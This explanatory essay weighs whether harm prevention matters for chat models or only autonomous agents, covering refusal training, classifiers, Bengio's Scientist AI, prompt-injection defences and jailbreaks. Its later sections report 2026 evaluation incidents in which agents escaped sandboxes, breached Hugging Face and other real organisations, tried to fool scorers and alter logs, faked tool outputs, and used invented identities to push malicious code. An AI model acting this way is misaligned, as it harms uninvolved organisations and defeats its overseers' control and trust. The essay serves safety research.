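# Does harm prevention matter for chat models or only for autonomous agents?

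## Chat models, agents and what harm prevention means

Harm prevention, for a language model, is the training, filtering and rule-making that developers do to stop the model from causing harm or helping a person cause it. Most of it developed around chat, where someone types a request and the model answers, or refuses if the request is dangerous enough. Developers now also run the same models as agents, which browse the web, execute code and send messages without a person approving each step. Some researchers think the serious danger begins with agents, and that refusals and filters in chat matter little by comparison. Judging that view requires knowing how a chat model differs from an agent and what each kind of prevention acts on.

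### One model, two uses

By itself, a language model only turns input into output, mostly text and sometimes images. The software around it determines whether it works as a chat model or as an agent. The launch announcement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a current model, describes the same model answering questions in ChatGPT and, when given control of a computer, filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar.

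A traveller in Dublin who wants a weekend in Lisbon for under 600 euros can ask a chat model, which tells her which airlines fly the route, which neighbourhood to stay in and roughly what the trip should cost. The model doesn't book anything, so she opens the airline's website, checks the price and enters her card number herself. If the model has invented a flight, she finds out when the airline doesn't list it.

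To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in a program called a scaffold or harness. The harness sends the model the traveller's request and a list of tools (a flight search, her calendar and a payment service), with the inputs each one needs. The model can then answer in ordinary text or produce a tool call, a structured command that names a tool and supplies its inputs (flight search, Dublin to Lisbon, Friday 7 May). The harness, not the model, runs the search, adds the results to the model's input and calls the model again. On the next pass the model might output a call to read the calendar, which shows a meeting on Friday afternoon, then one to search for evening flights and, some passes later, one to make a payment. The model keeps nothing between passes, so the harness also stores earlier steps and notes and feeds them back in. This stored material is the agent's memory.

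Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, use "agent" for something simpler, an ordinary chat-trained model with a handful of tools and no memory or planning. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, have a fuller system in mind and stress how much its inputs differ from a chat model's. A test question might tell a chat model outright that a company will replace it tomorrow, and ask what it would do. An agent inside that company would have to infer this from a cheerful email about an upgrade, mixed in with lunch plans and a fire-safety policy. The Lisbon agent faces a milder version of this problem, since much of what it reads is web pages written by strangers.

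Autonomy comes in degrees. A chat model with web search already makes tool calls, though they only read information. Another version of the booking assistant fills in the airline's form and stops at the payment button. A more autonomous version pays for anything under 600 euros without asking, and one with standing instructions might book a trip whenever a conference appears in the calendar. These systems differ in how much their tools can alter, how many steps they take before a person looks, and whether anyone can undo the result. "Chat model" and "agent" name the two ends of this range, and many commercial products fall between them.

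### The layers of prevention

A model fresh from its first stage of training, on an enormous body of text, simply continues whatever text it gets, harmful or not. Developers then train it to behave like an assistant, commonly with human feedback. People write example answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Raters next compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. From these comparisons a second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score *r*, such that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

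1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

When the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches one as A's lead grows. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If raters prefer a polite refusal to instructions for making a poison, such refusals score well and the model produces more of them.

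So a refusal is a learned tendency, and the model may well still contain the knowledge it withholds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distinguish a model's capabilities (what it would succeed at if it tried) from its propensities (how it tends to behave). Their example is a model that could instruct someone in building a bioweapon but refrains. Refusal training mainly changes the propensity. That is why an unusual phrasing can sometimes get an answer that a plain request would not, and why a person who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy and alter, can train it to stop refusing.

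Developers therefore add classifiers, which are separate models that estimate how likely the user's request, the answer, or both are to fall into a forbidden category. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the service blocks the answer or cuts it off partway. A lower threshold catches more dangerous text but also blocks more legitimate questions, such as those from chemistry students. Because the classifier is separate, a user who persuades the main model to give a forbidden answer must still get past the classifier.

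Account monitoring works on a longer timescale. A person can spread a harmful project over fifty innocent questions, and only someone looking at the whole history would notice. The company can then warn the user, close the account or go to the police. Much of this happens after the model has answered. Monitoring also requires a company that runs the service and can see the traffic, so nobody monitors a model running on a user's own computer.

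The last layer exists only where there are tools. The Lisbon agent might hold a payment card with a 600-euro limit, have permission to read the calendar but not change it, and need the traveller's click before any purchase. Ordinary software enforces these limits, whatever the model outputs. Gupta and colleagues wrote rules of this type to score an experiment. Each rule is a short function that checks the name of the tool and the details of the call. One flags a call when a required approval field is empty, or when the model has filled it with something like "skip_approval". The same function placed in front of a tool could stop the call. It would make some mistakes, since the rules also flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model. A rule of this kind also checks only the command, so a bank transfer with all its fields in order passes even if the overall task is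 fraudulent.

An agent can have all of these protections at once, but a chat model has no tool limits, so prevention has to work on the words or the account. The overlap matters for the dispute because someone who calls chat safeguards unimportant may mean the chat window or the training underneath it, which the agent shares.

### Misuse and misalignment

People who argue about which safeguards matter often have different harms in mind. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses a model to cause, for example by asking a chat model to draft a fake hotel invoice or having the booking agent use a stolen card. Misalignment is when a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not want. For example, the agent might find no flight to Lisbon under 600 euros and charge a second card it finds saved in the browser, even though the traveller asked for nothing wrong. Saying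 that a model has aims needn't imply that it has an inner life. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young count a system as having goals if assuming so helps predict its behaviour.

OpenAI built an evaluation to measure this kind of overstepping. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the released product's safeguards. GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

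Refusals are mainly a defence against misuse. They depend on the model recognising a bad request, and in the case of the second card there wasn't one. This is probably the best reason to doubt that chat safeguards protect anyone from agents. But the distinction between misuse and misalignment doesn't match the one between chat models and agents closely enough to support that doubt. A person can misuse an agent, and a chat model can be misaligned, for instance by flattering a user whom its developers wanted it to advise honestly. Some cases are hard to classify. If a stranger hides an instruction in a hotel's web page and the agent follows it, the stranger has misused someone else's agent. An agent that books June when the traveller said May has just made an error.

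### How long a task can an agent finish?

The argument for concentrating on agents is stronger now because agents can do much more than they could two years ago. The usual measure of their ability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as how long a human expert needs for tasks that an agent completes with a given probability, most often 50%.

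METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs an agent six times on each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Then it fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% horizon because the formula gives one half at t = h.

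In March 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, according to *How to game the METR plot*, which criticises the measure. In November 2026 METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. An increase from one hour to 27 in twenty months means doubling roughly every four months, which is close to the reported rate, but METR changed the tasks in between, so the two horizons aren't strictly comparable.

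The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A note by one of the measure's main authors (METR, 2026) gives an estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. Part of this uncertainty comes from a shortage of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the original set. The new set includes much longer tasks, but Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that its human times are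 mostly estimates.

Increasing an AI system's time horizon by the same multiple is also not equally hard at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

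A 27-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human 27 hours, not that it can work alone for 27 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. The 50% is an average across tasks, and success rates on individual tasks vary widely. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is a poor record for an employer, and METR notes that some work isn't worth handing over below 98% reliability. But on the tasks with mixed results, one success in six may be enough for a criminal who can easily try again.

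A bigger doubt is whether METR's results apply to ordinary work, because its standard tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working for the company's own researchers finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most for such work, well short of 27. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) puts the real-work horizon at 80% reliability at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 inside OpenAI, and finds projections from METR's chart 41 and 33 times too high. Those multiples are uncertain because the projections are reconstructed from a different index, not measured by METR, but it still seems right that the chart overstates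 horizons for real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

How reassuring this is depends on the harm. It is fairly easy to check whether an agent has broken into a computer system, so the benchmark figure may overstate its abilities there less than it does for running a research project. The horizon also measures only capability, not whether a model tends to overstep. It has very little bearing on chat, where a model that could not finish a ten-minute task might still write a convincing fraudulent email.

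### Three questions

The question of whether harm prevention matters for chat models or only for agents combines three questions, each with a different kind of evidence.

- **Can a model do serious harm without autonomy?** It could do so by giving someone information they would have struggled to find, by producing an image that is illegal to make, or through what it tells a person in distress. If any of these harms is serious, chat safeguards have a job to do however dangerous agents become.
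- **How does that harm compare with what agents can do?** A comparison has to subtract what people could already manage with a search engine, and it has to set harms that have happened beside ones that researchers have seen only in tests.
- **Does prevention trained in chat help once the model acts?** Gupta and colleagues observe that developers train and test safety overwhelmingly on text, and that whether a learned refusal also governs tool calls is a separate matter. If it does, even a person who cares only about agents has a reason to care about chat training. If it doesn't, a model's good manners in conversation could leave its users more confident in the agent than they should be.

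## The argument that the danger begins with autonomous action

People think the serious danger starts with agents for different reasons. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, fears that people will lose control of systems that pursue their own goals. Shawn Li and Yue Zhao, computer scientists at the University of Southern California, think refusal is the wrong kind of protection once a model can act. Some writers on AI safety forums argue that tricking a chat model into saying something forbidden reveals little about whether AI will turn against people. None of these positions means that chat safeguards are useless, though it's easy to get that impression.

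### Bengio's case against agency

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues define agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. Agency comes in degrees and has three "pillars". Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, as when a chess program favours winning over losing. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but has no affordances, so they can't change anything.

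Their argument starts with training. Imitating human text can lead a model to reproduce human goals, such as staying alive, in situations nobody planned for. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to earn high scores, but the score rarely captures exactly what people want. Even a correct score can teach the wrong goal. In one well-known experiment, an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that always sat at the end of a video-game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

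Staying on helps a system achieve nearly any goal, because it can do nothing more once it is switched off. Gaining resources and influence helps too. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect a capable agent to resist shutdown, and to hide this until open resistance could succeed. If the agent also surpassed people at persuasion, hacking and long-term planning, people might never regain control. Bengio and colleagues give no probability for this and appeal instead to the precautionary principle: when an outcome could be as bad as human extinction and nobody knows how likely it is, developers should establish that such systems are safe before building them.

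Bengio and colleagues claim that this danger requires all three pillars, so that removing one would prevent most ways of losing control. Their alternative, the Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence, drops the goals and cuts the affordances down to reporting probabilities. One part of it, the world model, generates theories *T* that might explain the data *D*, and gives each a weight:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−length of T in bits).

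A theory gets a high weight if it fits the data and is short. The other part, the inference machine, estimates the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X* by averaging over the theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D), summed over all T.

If asked whether the evening flight to Lisbon will leave on time, the system might report a probability of 0.8 and do nothing else. The weighting also gives some reason to expect no hidden agenda, because a theory with ten extra bits of goal-pursuing instructions would start out 1,024 times less likely. In practice, a neural network would only approximate these sums.

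The Scientist AI, which doesn't exist yet, is very different from today's chat models. Bengio and colleagues write that training on human feedback typically makes a language model goal-directed, and that even a system confined to one computer has some affordances, because it can influence the people who talk to it. By their definition, an ordinary chat assistant is already somewhat agentic, so their argument about the Scientist AI doesn't show that chat models are harmless.

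### Misuse of a system that only answers questions

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious user could use a Scientist AI to do harm, for example by designing bioweapons, improving explosives or writing propaganda to sway an election. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, having other software do it, and feeding the results back in. Even when nobody intends harm, the system's answers can affect the world because people act on them. For instance, a published election forecast can change the election.

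Their main technical remedy is a guardrail, so the best-known proposal for AI without agency still includes a filter on its answers. A second copy of the Scientist AI does the job that classifiers do for today's chat models. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview that Bengio co-wrote, adds that developers will have to restrict access and that a public version should reject questions about how an agent would behave.

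The argument became more formal in 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, trace the danger to "learned implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. They propose that training should never reward or select a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. For such training they derive a bound:

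P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Some fraction of the predictors with about the same training error would be dangerous. *R* is the largest such fraction at any level of error, and *C* is the most that training might accidentally increase that fraction. The authors expect *R* to be tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards that pattern. The inequality is a theorem, but the authors argue only informally that *R* and *C* are small.

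The theorem also covers only harm that arises from the predictor's own hidden goals, and the paper puts deliberate misuse by humans out of scope. Yet the paper also discusses two cases that don't need an autonomous agent. It gives sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree, as a present-day example of misalignment, which can harm vulnerable users by endorsing dangerous beliefs. It also says misalignment may be involved when a malicious user gets dangerous knowledge out of a model despite its safety training.

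Bengio's attitude to agents has softened somewhat. The abstract of his invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* (2026), still recommends non-agentic systems as the safer path. But in a May 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that the next step after the guardrail is an agent built from the honest predictor. His objection is now to agency that nobody specified or can check. Although he is the most prominent critic of AI agents, he also told the interviewer that people misusing AI to concentrate power is probably a likelier catastrophe than loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to avoid loss of control.

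### Refusal as a category error

In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) focus more on what refusal can and can't do than on catastrophe. They define content harm as harm that depends only on a model's output. A piece of disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it, so a developer can collect harmful outputs, label them and train a model not to produce them. Refusing prevents the harm because the harm is in the text the model withholds.

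Action harm depends on facts outside the output. Let auth(a) be the authority that an action *a* uses, and let *A* be the authority that the user granted. The action is over-privileged when

auth(a) ⊈ A,

that is, when it uses some authority that the user didn't grant. It also matters where the instruction came from, since an agent may be following a stranger's web page instead of its user. A command to pay an airline 550 euros reads the same whether or not the traveller approved it. Li and Zhao conclude that a model can't learn to tell the two cases apart from the text, and that using refusal to prevent action harm is a category error. Refusing is usually the wrong response anyway. The traveller wants a booking that stays within her limits, and an agent that declines the job has failed her.

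Li and Zhao propose three tests for an action. It shows competence if it accomplishes what the user intended, restraint if auth(a) stays within *A*, and resistance if it doesn't carry out a malicious request or an injected instruction. An action is "aligned" only if it passes all three. Standard benchmarks record only whether a model refused malicious requests and complied with harmless ones. Suppose the Lisbon agent checks the traveller's Friday meeting with a tool that can only read her calendar, and on another run uses one that opens her whole email account. Both runs get full marks. Li and Zhao are clearly right that these benchmarks miss the difference, and no experiment is needed to show it.

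Li and Zhao's remedy is least privilege, a rule from 1970s computer security that gives a program only the authority its task requires. Software outside the model checks every proposed tool call against the user's grant and the source of the instruction, then allows the call, narrows it or refers it to a person. Because the guarantee comes from this check, they think developers could remove some of the defensive training from the model itself. The main difficulty is writing down *A*. A 600-euro limit is easy to specify, but "sort out my trip" is not. Li and Zhao list this as an open problem, along with what an agent may pass on to other agents working for it.

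### What Li and Zhao's figures show

Many of their figures come from their earlier study, *The Autonomy Tax* (2026). It tested three defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. StruQ separates instructions from data with special formatting, while SecAlign and Meta's version of it train the model on pairs of better and worse responses. The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They attempted 97 harmless agent tasks and then answered a separate set of 350 prompts, 289 of them attacks.

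| Model and defence | Failed at first step | Ran out of steps | Refused attacks | Refused harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, none | 3.1% | 13.4% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 77.3% | 19.6% | 37.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 47.4% | 36.1% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1, Meta SecAlign | 5.2% | 14.4% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| Mistral, none | 2.1% | 49.5% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 76.3% | 85.6% | 18.0% | 54.5% |
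| Mistral, SecAlign | 46.4% | 99.0% | 6.6% | 36.1% |

Both defences made Llama 3 refuse far fewer attacks and far more harmless prompts, which suggests that more safety training can hurt. Li and Zhao attribute this to shortcuts, in which the model learns which words tend to appear in attacks, then rejects technical documents that contain them and misses attacks that don't.

The position paper sometimes makes the damage sound more uniform than it was. It reports that timeouts rose from 13% to as much as 99%, but the 13% is for Llama 3 and the 99% is for Mistral, which already timed out on half its tasks without a defence. Llama 3 with StruQ failed at the first step on 77% of tasks but still finished 80% of all tasks, against 87% without the defence, so it usually recovered. Meta's version of SecAlign barely reduced competence, although it lowered the rate at which the model refused attacks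 from 79.6% to 68.0%. The paper opens with a defended agent that deletes a user's account on a stranger's instruction, and puts the rate for such attacks at 78%. In the earlier study, 78% is the rate at which one category of attack got past Llama 3 with StruQ, compared with 22% without the defence.

The "undefended" models had already had some chat training, which is a bigger problem for the argument against such training. *The Autonomy Tax* describes them as having no safety training, but it also defines them as instruction-tuned, which means they had learned to behave as assistants. A model that had only learned to continue text would be very unlikely to have turned down 82.7% of attacks. The study shows that a narrow defence can damage a model's existing judgement, which probably came from the ordinary chat training whose value is in dispute.

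Li and Zhao's other main source is *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark they built with others that covers email, online shopping and file systems. *FORTIS* tests models with no attacker and no added defence. By their summary, the strongest model chose the wrong skill (a packaged set of abilities) for more than one request in three, and models kept to least privilege from start to finish on fewer than 15% of requests. When models erred, they mostly took more authority than they needed. The suggested reason is that broad tools are easier to call, because narrow ones often require the model to specify a folder or an account.

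These results measure whether an agent used more authority than the task needed, whereas Li and Zhao's definition concerns the authority the user granted. A traveller who connects her whole email account has arguably authorised the agent to use all of it. Using that much access to check one meeting is careless and increases the damage if something goes wrong, but it isn't the same as breaking a rule she set.

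Their boldest claim is that training can't produce restraint, because the model never sees what permissions it has been granted. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this. In each of 544 simulated scenarios, an agent could choose among three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could do the job. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, used a broad tool before exhausting the narrow ones in 64.9% of scenarios. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each did so in under 10%. Failures made this more common. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35.

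Yang and colleagues agree with Li and Zhao that general safety training doesn't reliably produce this kind of restraint, but they found that training models specifically to prefer the narrowest sufficient tool substantially reduced unnecessary use of broad tools. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that visible privilege labels reduced premature use of broad tools in every model where it occurred at a measurable rate, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. An agent can still ignore a label, so the case for enforcing limits outside the model remains strong. But the claim that training can't help looks wrong, at least where developers tell the model what its tools can do.

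### Jailbreaks and kitchen knives

The forum argument goes back to the early days of ChatGPT, when users traded "jailbreaks", prompts that got it to produce slurs or bomb-making instructions. Some people took these as proof that OpenAI couldn't align its own model. Others replied that this was misuse, since the user wanted the text and got it. We don't expect a kitchen knife to stop working in the wrong hands, or call a kind person dangerous because a con artist once fooled them. On this view, real misalignment would be harmful behaviour that no user steered the model towards.

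It is reasonable to say that a forbidden answer that took hours of ingenuity to extract is weak evidence of what the model does in ordinary use. But the developer tried to train the model to refuse, so the model has failed to do what its developer wanted, even if the user is delighted. The effort required also matters, because if a mild prompt is enough, people will get harmful answers by accident. As for the knife, many countries restrict who can buy one and where they can carry it.

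Some of the same writers were more troubled by early conversations in which Microsoft's Bing Chat became hostile and manipulative towards users who, in the writers' view, had not provoked it. They regarded this chat behaviour as closer to a true alignment failure.

### The shared argument

Put together, these positions suggest an argument that none of their authors makes in full:

1. The worst outcomes require a system that pursues goals through its own actions.
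2. A chat model takes no actions, so it does harm only when a person misuses its answers.
3. Misuse and misalignment are separate problems, so preventing one does little about the other.
4. Training a model to refuse in conversation does little to restrain it as an agent.
5. Therefore, harm prevention in chat matters little.

The first premise is nearly true by definition if "worst outcomes" means AI escaping human control, but it's much less certain if the phrase includes everything that could kill or oppress a great many people. In the dictatorship that Bengio fears, humans choose the goals. In his bioweapon example, humans also carry out the actions, and the system only answers questions. Whether present chat models could give that much help is an empirical question.

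Sycophancy and Bing Chat are counterexamples to the second premise. A user who asks for honest advice and gets flattery hasn't misused the model. An answer may also cause harm by influencing a person's decision to act, yet the premise treats that decision as a barrier between the answer and the harm.

Richard Ngo rejects the third premise in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on research he did at OpenAI. As AI systems become agents, he argues, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something by itself. After that instruction, misuse and misalignment could look identical. For example, a booking agent would make the same tool calls whether its user told it to charge a stolen card or it took someone's card unasked, so one monitor could catch both.

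Ngo also says that monitoring users for abuse takes much of the same infrastructure as monitoring models for bad behaviour. Detecting a model that changes its behaviour later, he says, is much like detecting one that someone has sabotaged to respond to a hidden trigger. He suggests that researchers think instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately, without worrying too much about who is in charge.

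He presents this as a provocation, and it goes a little too far. The two cases differ only in the first instruction, which is where the model can refuse. An agent that turns down the stolen-card job never reaches the payment page. If people increasingly misuse AI by delegating tasks to it, refusing harmful tasks becomes more valuable, though it still does nothing about agents that overstep on harmless ones. Refusal also won't stop everyone. Ngo points out that the worst bioweapons have probably come from states, which will have their own AI regardless of what a company's chat model refuses to say.

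The fourth premise, that chat training does little to restrain agents, has better support, though the support is indirect. Li and Zhao studied injection defences and the choice of tools. Their results don't show whether a model that refuses to write a fraudulent email will also refuse to send one. Direct tests of refusal in tool use are better evidence of that.

Even if all four premises were true, they would show at most that agents are the larger danger, not that chat harms don't matter. That conclusion also requires the premise that chat safeguards prevent little harm, which neither Bengio nor Li and Zhao argue for. In fact, Li and Zhao call moderation and refusal training genuine tools for content harm and exclude them from their criticism.

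The conclusion is easier to defend as a claim about priorities. Safety researchers and computing power are scarce, and a team that spends the year perfecting refusals isn't building limits on tools. That could justify moving effort towards agents even if chat harms are serious. But it depends on how much harm another year of work would prevent in each area, which can't be determined just by showing that agents pose more danger in total.

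## Harm done by agents in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence for prioritising agents in harm prevention is a series of accidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that agents they were testing for hacking ability had acted against real organisations, though nobody had told the agents to leave the exercise. In such tests, an agent typically has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Criminals and spies had already used agents for deliberate break-ins in 2025. A model might have stopped those break-ins by refusing to help, but refusals could not have stopped the accidents.

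### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, which the company ran on several models. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the trouble. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, attacking a piece of software inside its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

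On 8 July, agents stuck on these tasks began leaving each other messages in a software service that their sandboxes could reach. They also used flaws in that service to get onto the internet, where some of them looked for solutions on other companies' systems. One agent found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and shared them with the rest. Over the next few days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in an update to its first statement that the agents also got into four accounts on four other services.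 Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating.

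METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours the agents had worked out a cheat that produced the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to fool the scorer and alter the logs. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack, most commonly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check whether a flag had been obtained by cheating, so the break-in didn't improve the agents' scores.

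OpenAI blames both the models' behaviour and gaps in its own precautions. During training, the research model had increasingly earned rewards by probing and tampering with its test environment, and agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. They also adopted each other's goals. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers and other safeguards that it uses in its products, and its monitoring of models' reasoning didn't cover the test. OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

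Parts of this look like what Bengio and colleagues warned about. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. But a few volunteered to end their own runs so that the rest could learn how the scorer reacted, which does not look like self-preservation. Greenblatt also reports that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, although more than 7% of the transcripts contained tool outputs that an agent had deliberately faked, all in tests that were easy to notice.

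### Anthropic's agents and three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, so there were three incidents. Every agent had a flag to capture and a prompt stating that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were actually online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments.

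Claude Opus 4.7 caused the worst damage. It was meant to attack a fictional company with the same name as a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the practice target, it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on, twice reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise.

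Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company that scans published code for malware. The agent obtained the company's credentials and used them to gain further access. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the code would be a real and unacceptable attack if the internet was real. It later dismissed this concern, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged.

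The third model, an internal research version, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later found that the machine had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped.

None of the affected organisations had contacted Anthropic. The two that it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's agents didn't escape from anything, because the institute had given them internet access on purpose, to see what they could do with the resources of a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In late July it ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, spread over 10 runs:

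| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent malicious files to real people and left notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used what it had left behind.

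The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that some actions had a limited effect and that in several cases only human vigilance prevented worse outcomes. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut everything down within an hour.

AISI attributes the behaviour to the agents' persistence in trying to finish a hard task. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the task harder by leading the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI also hadn't told the agents to stay away from real people, because this had seemed unnecessary with models that had been through alignment training. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its agents had violated rules on internet access. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's statement that it never gave specific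 instructions against using the open internet.

### Bad tests or bad behaviour?

Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Its models had instructions to attack and had been told, falsely, that nothing was real. They had no reason to be suspicious of a realistic target, since hacking tests are full of realistic details. By this reasoning, most of the blame belongs to whoever ran the tests. Anthropic also saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal.

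This is a good defence of what the agents did while they believed the assurance. It doesn't cover Opus 4.7, which recognised that the company was real and kept going. It also doesn't fully excuse Mythos 5, which tried several ways to get money for a phone number so that it could open an account and publish its code. Anthropic says this fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed.

The defence applies even less to the other two cases. OpenAI's test environment had flaws, but the agents had to find and exploit them to get out. One noted in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed the risk against the goal. At AISI, the misleading prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI is less sure than OpenAI about what its agents understood, and says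 the evidence is mixed on whether they thought they were in a fictional scenario.

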